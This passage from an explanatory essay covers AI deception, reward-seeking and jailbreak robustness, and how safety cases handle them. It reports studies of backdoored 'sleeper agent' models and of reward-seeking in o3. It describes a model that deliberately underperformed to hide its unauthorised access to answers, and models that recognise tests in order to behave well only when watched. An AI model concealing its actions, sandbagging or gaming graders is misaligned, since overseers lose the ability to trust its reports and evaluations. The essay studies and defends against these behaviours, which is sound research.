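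Soares admits that the laboratory story is fanciful. Commenting on a draft, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the AI would go through an abstract network when a more ordinary route was probably available, and Soares thought the question was fair. The sales assistant would not need such an elaborate method to deceive. Xu also thought that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly plan to train it to report its own internal workings faithfully, rather than just penalise deceptive behaviour. Soares replied that some researchers at major laboratories seemed to consider penalties a workable plan, and that shallow training in honest reporting would run into similar trouble.

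### Honesty as a goal

The argument depends on the AI having aims that deception would serve. Soares accepts this and describes two ways a developer could avoid the problem. One is to build an AI for which the correct answer to "should I deceive the operators?" is always no. The other is to make sure that the AI's thoughts never combine in a way that leads it to exploit deception, which requires a detailed understanding of how the AI thinks.

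The first is what people usually mean when they say that an AI should value honesty. A penalty leaves the dishonest plan as attractive as before and blocks one way of reaching it. If the AI cares whether its operators understand what it is doing, *X* and *X*′ both become unattractive, provided it recognises both as dishonest. Its general reasoning then helps the developer, because an AI that wants its operators to understand would have a reason to ask what the solution to its network problem means for them. Translating the solution back into ordinary terms would show that it avoids their inspection. But training has to produce this goal, and a slightly wrong version of it, such as never saying anything false, has loopholes. Soares considers it "rather tricky" to make an AI care deeply about something.

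People are some evidence that the ability to deceive can exist without the inclination. Most adults can lie to their friends for gain, but many rarely do, even when they would get away with it. They don't usually calculate what they would gain from each lie and then stop themselves. However, human scruples depend on how a situation looks. Soares observes that people who would refuse to stab even a hundred civilians might still drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands. A reluctance to lie to someone's face may likewise not extend to a deceptive plan that is described as a scheduling problem.

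A different reply is that training is unlikely to produce the dangerous combination of traits. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton considers deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Such a model would need several traits, including long-term goals and awareness of its own situation. Wheaton argues that these two are very unlikely to appear in pretraining and that later training is unlikely to produce the traits in a dangerous order. The estimate excludes models that simply try to maximise their reward, the kind for which researchers now have the most evidence.

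### What training does to the inclination

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known early experiment on whether safety training removes a hidden inclination. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The researchers planted the inclination deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would create one.

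Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for an inclination that nobody had put there. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automatic one, scores the model's outputs. A model that does whatever it thinks the grader rewards is called a reward-seeker. It behaves exactly like a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed:

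1. An AI model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. It wrote a second collection in which the two preferences were swapped.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection.
4. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

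They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's belief about whether honesty would score well grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version could keep its promise and usually did when it thought honesty would score well, so it treated honesty more as a way to score than as a goal. Similar experiments on trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, also found that sensitivity to the grader rose over the run, while preferences between users, developers and EU law changed comparatively little.

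To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please either the grader, users or the company's leadership, and the method correctly identified which one each model was trying to please. But they can't rule out that the documents favoured one party in a way they hadn't noticed. The results also cover only coding tasks, and they are weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, which did have safety training.

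Seeking reward can lead to deception when a deceptive answer scores better. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model came up with the concealment itself, unlike in Hagendorff's puzzles.

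Training does not always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on published versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no increase in reward-seeking. Olmo probably had far less of this training than o3, so the two results may be compatible. They suggest that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough to produce the inclination.

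### Why traits spread without a reward

A trait can become common in training although nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. Give each answer a score *s*, which is 1 if the answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let *ω* be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

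Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

the covariance between the two. For instance, suppose 40% of answers show the trait and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.09 and that of the others by 0.94. The share rises by 0.4 × 1.09 − 0.4, or 3.6 percentage points. It makes no difference whether the trait helped to earn the reward or merely accompanied something that did.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with another person's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half of the time in training, the model followed almost every suggestion in a later test where all of them were wrong. This is probably because a model that can't do a sum is right 25% of the time if it guesses among four options, but at least 50% of the time if it accepts the suggestion. The equation closely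 predicted the change.

The covariance can also be negative, in which case training suppresses the trait. If graders reliably catch lies, lying should become rarer. A developer can therefore influence a model's inclination to deceive by changing which lies graders catch, but graders that miss skilful lies will mainly discourage clumsy ones.

General strategies also have the advantage that practice on one task can help on others. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which an AI can solve each training task either with a skill specific to that task or by reasoning about what the grader wants. Practice at a specific skill helps mostly on similar tasks, while practice at guessing what graders want may help on all of them. If the tasks are varied enough, the AI in the model comes to rely mostly on reasoning about the grader, even if it rarely did so at first. The result assumes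 that this reasoning helps on average and transfers to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. A commenter objected that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops such ideas into a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait spread, and tests it on real training runs. It likewise predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

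This is the best reason to suspect that the inclination is partly tied to usefulness, because varied training is also what makes a model useful for many purposes. But honesty is a general strategy too. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour well outside the training examples, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. The resulting model did better than one trained with the same computing power on more than 80% of over 50 tests. *RL creates split personas* is more pessimistic, suggesting that a model learns to adopt whichever character is rewarded in a given context. Training in good behaviour may therefore never be enough while other training tasks reward bad behaviour, though the paper's author says this is far from proven. If it is right, the remedy is to fix the tasks that reward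 cheating, which is laborious but doesn't remove any useful ability.

### Who does the searching

In a jailbreak, someone outside the model does the searching, so the developer has to keep *q*(*x*) low for every input an attacker might find. When a model deceives people unasked, there is no outside attacker. The model itself would have to search for a way past its training, and it would do so only if it had an aim that deception served. Training that removed the aim would end the search and could leave the model just as good at tutoring and negotiation. Lowering the average of *q*(*x*) is also easier than lowering its maximum. In this respect, an inclination to deceive may be more fixable than a weakness to jailbreaks. (A user who asks a model to write a scam is an outside attacker again, whatever the model's own inclinations.)

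It is harder to check a fix for an inclination to deceive than a fix for jailbreaks. Testers can try jailbreaks themselves, and when they succeed, they can read the harmful answer. To measure an inclination, they need the model to behave as it would when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model deceives people in 20% of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, 100 of them would almost certainly expose it. If it recognised 95% of them, it would have a 37% chance of passing all 100, and if it recognised 99.9%, a 98% chance. Recognising a test takes the same attention to context that helps a model notice a planted instruction, so this problem probably gets worse as models improve.

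Training has the same difficulty. *Why "training against scheming" is hard* lists four ways for it to fail: the training situations are too narrow, pressure from other goals weakens the training's effect, the model finds loopholes in the scoring, or the model conceals its aims. More varied examples should help with the first, as they do with jailbreaks, but they can't help with the last, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full marks on every example, leaving nothing for training to correct. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found signs of a related problem when they trained OpenAI models against covert behaviour. According to Højmark and colleagues, the improvement generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

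Some checks don't depend on fooling the model. The synthetic-document method changes the model's beliefs before the test and never mentions a grader's preference in the prompt. When researchers stated such a preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap. Another check is to examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being graded in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. However, awareness of a grader isn't deception, and nobody knows how many cases this kind of monitoring misses.

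Researchers can also watch what happens in ordinary use. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes an experiment from 2000 in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from copying themselves faster. Ofria measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms, which had no thoughts, evolved to stop copying whenever they were in the test. Making the test harder to recognise didn't solve the problem, but detecting fast copying as it began and stopping it then did. Copies are easy to count, however, while a user who asks a model something they can't check themselves may not notice a false answer.

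## What the distinction means for safety cases

A developer that can't remove a weakness, or can't tell whether training has removed it, still has to decide whether to release the model. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which ties the argument to "a given application in a given environment". A case for a customer support chatbot therefore doesn't carry over to a coding agent built on the same model. Aerospace, nuclear and car companies have long written safety cases, and Feakins notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that leading AI developers now include them in their safety policies.

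Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot won't help amateurs make a nerve agent. The argument is that skilled testers failed to get such help and that amateurs are less skilled. The evidence is the record of the tests. A defeater is a fact that would break the argument even if the evidence were accurate. Here, an amateur could download a jailbreak that someone more skilled had published. The developer has to answer that, perhaps by showing that it finds and blocks published jailbreaks before amateurs can make much use of them.

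People who want to release a product have little reason to look for defeaters. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft crashed, Charles Haddon-Cave's review proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on what could fail. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends using both. Outside experts would write a risk case against the AI system, and a regulator would weigh it against the developer's safety case.

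### Arguments that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four kinds, which they explain by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber doesn't steal. In a deference argument, the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety. (Control arguments, in which the robber is in jail, rely on restrictions around the model.)

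In an inability argument, developers claim that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if someone removed every restriction. To test this, they train the model on demonstrations of safe substitutes for the dangerous task, then check whether it can do the substitutes. Jailbreaks don't affect this argument, because the model would have no dangerous abilities for them to unlock. Clymer and colleagues rate such tests as practical and potentially strong evidence, but weak for highly capable systems, which would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expects early safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to need something else.

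If a dangerous ability is separable from the useful ones, a developer can remove it and test the model again, as O'Brien and colleagues did with knowledge of biological threats. If it comes with a useful ability, the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the dangerous one. For example, a company can't sell a model that repairs unknown security flaws and also claim that the model is unable to find them.

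In a trustworthiness argument, a developer accepts that a model could do harm but claims that it won't. Jailbreaks directly threaten that claim. Clymer and colleagues call models "pushovers" if they behave well when testers put in a little effort but give way when users put in much more. Some failures are also so rare that testers never see them, but they will appear once millions of people use the model. A developer can fix a bug-like flaw and restore the argument. When a weakness comes with an ability, the developer can't honestly claim that no jailbreak exists, only that users are unlikely to find one in time. Clymer and colleagues suggest locking an account for longer after each failed attempt, as phones do after a wrong PIN. This should work well against an attacker who needs thousands of tries, but it won't stop a jailbreak that somebody has already perfected, or a request to repair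 code, which doesn't look like an attack.

Engineers usually deal with rare failures through redundancy. A car has separate brakes on its wheels, so one snapped cable doesn't cause a crash. Developers can similarly have several models check each other, but this only works if the models don't all fail together. A weakness that comes with an ability is worse than a bug in this respect, because every model with the ability shares it. A second model that reads instructions in the same way may therefore add much less protection than a second brake does.

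Deference arguments, in which people rely on an AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe, have the same problem, but in the adviser. It has to read documents and respond to reasons, so planted instructions or a clever false argument could mislead it.

### Fixing a flaw and testing again

When a flaw is bug-like, the developer can fix it and add the results of a new test to the safety case, but the test has to cover more than the attack that prompted the fix. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of xAI's Grok model using 500 jailbreaks that experts had assembled from known techniques. Ten of them worked as universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3, and none did on Grok 4.5. A retest limited to biology would have missed that the newer version did no better, and sometimes worse, on chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive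 and cyber threats.

A model can also pass a jailbreak test by learning what jailbreaks look like. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% across the systems it tested. It predicts that as developers train for such tests, more systems will refuse anything with the features of a known jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Claude v1.3 did this with role play in 2023. The benchmark may later add a separate test of whether a model is refusing because of the jailbreak's form or because of the harmful request. A model that refuses only because of the form is patched against one technique, and it also refuses harmless requests that share that form.

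No retest can support a claim that a weakness that comes with ability is gone. The developer can still argue that attacks take a lot of effort, that it will detect them, that it will respond quickly, or that a successful attack can do only limited harm.

### A safety case for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build a case from such claims. Its hypothetical assistant could help with a large-scale attack if it had no safeguards, so the paper cannot use an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues claim instead that with safeguards, the expected harm from the assistant stays below a threshold. They consider novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

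1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what such an attacker would need to ask.
2. Testers try to get the requests answered, using anything a novice could use, including other AI models and jailbreaks bought on the black market. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes. Each answer counts in proportion to how helpful it is compared with an answer from the model without safeguards.
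3. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them but lets them carry on. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the testers' totals.
4. A mathematical model converts the extra time into an estimate of risk.
5. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below the threshold, and keeps testing afterwards. If the estimate is heading over the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

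In the fourth step, yearly risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) the chance that an attempt succeeds after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work. Safeguards delay success. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) days, then

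*p*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*),

where *p*₀ is the chance of success without safeguards and *p*₁ the chance with them.

Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and can make five a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, it takes 60. Of 100 people who try each year, perhaps 30 would keep going for 20 days but only three for 60. If a tenth of those who get all the answers succeed, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 3 to 0.3 a year. The developer subtracts the successes that would have happened without the assistant and compares the harm from the rest with the threshold.

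This calculation still works if jailbreaks exist and nobody can remove the weakness behind them, provided that exploiting it takes time. But if a harmful request looks just like a harmless one, *E*(*r*) is zero, *p*₁ equals *p*₀, and the safeguards achieve nothing. The developer would then have to either establish who is asking or reduce *D*, for example by using the model to repair important software before attackers reach it.

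Allowing a month for a response works only if the attack is slow. Clymer and colleagues simulated safeguards suddenly collapsing after someone publishes a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, so a response within a month was fast enough. They leave faster attacks as an open problem and acknowledge that the safety case is hard to make when a few requests can do great harm. This is a serious gap for cybersecurity, where one answer can reveal a flaw.

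The simulation assumes that once the safeguards fail, the assistant is as useful to attackers as one that never had any. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' recommendation that safety cases for leading models not rely on jailbreaks making the models much less capable. The jailbreak tax can still affect the second step, because testers get less credit for garbled answers. A developer who reuses the testers' results for a stronger model could overestimate the protection, because the stronger model may give a good answer to the same jailbreak.

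Much also depends on the testers, who Clymer and colleagues think should own no shares in the company and should earn large sums when they succeed. Anthropic has run a similar program, the bug bounty in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which paid up to $35,000. It required participants to document how they developed an attack and estimate how long it took, which is the kind of evidence needed for *E*(*r*). Other inputs, such as how many people will attempt an attack, come mostly from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so its output is better for comparing safeguards than for establishing that a risk is, say, one in a thousand.

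The case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2025, its evidence included the judgement that models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgement needs regular review because training against covert behaviour generalised worse when models were more aware of their graders.

### Learning to block a technique from one example

A deadline for responding to a new technique is of little use unless the developer can block the technique after seeing it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six known techniques, including many-shot jailbreaking, ciphers and conversations that gradually lead up to a harmful request. They gave five defences as few as one successful example of each technique. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per technique, aimed at other harmful requests.

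The best defence trained an input classifier on the imitations together with ordinary requests. Averaged over three models, it made the original techniques more than 240 times less successful, and altered versions it had not seen more than 15 times less successful. One such alteration was Morse code, after training on simple ciphers. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. When the classifier was trained only on copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

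The underlying model didn't change, and could still learn from harmful examples in its prompt. Recognising an attack from outside the model can therefore be quick even when the weakness behind it is hard to remove. This stops a technique and some close variants, but not the whole class of attacks. Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions themselves, whereas a real attacker would keep adjusting the attack until one got past the new classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the system responds might design attacks around it.

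Their method also needs an example of a jailbreak to learn from. They assume the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if not in time to block the answer. They expect rapid response to be inadequate where a single answer can cause substantial harm.

### A race between finding and fixing

The faster a developer blocks attacks that work, the less time attackers have to use them. As a simplification, suppose attackers search for *F* days until they find a method that works, the developer takes *B* days to block it, and the attackers then start again. The attackers have a working method for a fraction *B*/(*F* + *B*) of the time.

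| Days to find a method | Blocked in 3 days | Blocked in 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9% | 3% |
| 10 | 23% | 9% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |

Search times can fall from 30 days to three without any attacker becoming more skilled. The first success comes about ten times sooner if ten groups search independently, discoveries come at random, and the groups share what they find. To get back to 9%, the developer would have to block each method in about seven hours.

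Ordinary software may already be going through a similar change. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that AI has made security flaws easier to find, so the bottleneck is shifting to deciding which ones matter and fixing them. Anthropic is trying to shorten *B* for jailbreaks. In its account of the Fable 5 episode, it announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class.

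If attackers are using up a limited stock of bugs, each fix should make the next bug take longer to find, but if the weakness comes with an ability, the next successful attack may take about as long to find as the last. A record of search times would therefore be useful evidence in a safety case. The developer would also have to report false positives, because a classifier that blocks more and more requests of every kind also lengthens the search.

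The model leaves out a lot. For example, attackers may keep a method secret, and the developer can't start blocking it until someone notices. If attackers take 30 days to find a method, use it unnoticed for 27 and lose it three days later, they have a working method half of the time rather than 9% of the time. If an AI model's weights can be downloaded, *B* is infinite for copies already in circulation, so the first working method works on those copies forever.

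The length of each opening matters as well as the total time. Openings that cover 9% of a year could be eleven of three days each or a single one of 33 days. The single long opening is much more useful to someone who needs weeks of continuous help with a weapon, while either pattern may be enough for someone who needs one working exploit.

### What frameworks and rules require

Developers' own frameworks mostly call for resistance to attack rather than immunity. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4's safeguards, Anthropic set out to show that the safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It conceded that this standard might have several reasonable interpretations.

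Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, is more specific about jailbreaks. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For models that could help create new kinds of weapons, even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. The words "reliably" and "sustainably" allow for jailbreaks that work occasionally or briefly, which suits a weakness that developers can contain but not fix.

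These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. It expects to meet the standard for known weapons but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. Anthropic itself plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy's first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

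Under the policy, early safety cases for models that might sabotage people's work are expected to rely heavily on what the models can't do. Later ones would add monitoring, restrictions and evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive. That order makes sense if the ability to deceive comes with other useful abilities.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, applies to providers of the most advanced models. They agree to assess continuously whether their safeguards work, and to repeat the full risk assessment after adding safeguards to a model whose risks were unacceptable. The code often sets the state of the art as the minimum, so a developer that ignores a known and practical fix would struggle to defend that choice. It also encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly harming useful biomedical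 abilities, and recognises that such precision takes more effort.

Providers also have to give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Another firm, Gilbert + Tobin, notes that the code's examples of safeguards include phased access, which starts with registered users who reach the model through the company's own service. Phased access is especially useful against weaknesses that might need repeated patching, because the company can still change its safeguards or withdraw the model.

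Government institutes have published methods and run tests, but a developer doesn't need their approval in the way an aircraft maker needs a certificate. The UK AI Security Institute published a five-step process in 2025, which Clymer and colleagues followed. In this process, a developer defines the attacker and the harm, describes its safeguards, gathers evidence before release and during use, and puts the results into a safety case. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

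### How much to demand

Developers could call a weakness inherent as an excuse not to fix it. The results of Timm and colleagues show why regulators shouldn't accept the label without evidence. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading companies' models. For Grok 4.5, it was about $58, and 385 of the 500 expert-designed jailbreaks were universal, meaning they worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area of serious harm. Timm and colleagues say that publicly described methods, which other developers already use in their products, could prevent such failures.

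A developer who calls a weakness inherent should have to explain why competitors with similarly capable models don't have it, or what those competitors gave up to avoid it. Sometimes the developer can do so. For example, part of Fable 5's resistance comes from blocking many requests that are probably harmless, and another company might reasonably decide that its users need answers to them.

Requiring that a model have no jailbreaks at all would stop every release for general use. Anthropic considers complete robustness probably impossible for any model, and the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. The institute's results support this view independently of Anthropic, which has an interest in a standard it can meet.

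Some harms, however, are so severe and quick that making attacks harder isn't enough. If one successful request could lead to mass deaths before anyone can respond, the misuse case fails by its own standard. The developer should then remove the ability, restrict it to people it has vetted, or not release the model.

Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Developers would have to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of a listed jailbreak reliably produces practical help with an attack. The list contains 67 building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. The standard leaves methods that adapt to the model's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, to later versions. A determined expert could therefore still jailbreak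 a model that meets the standard, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.
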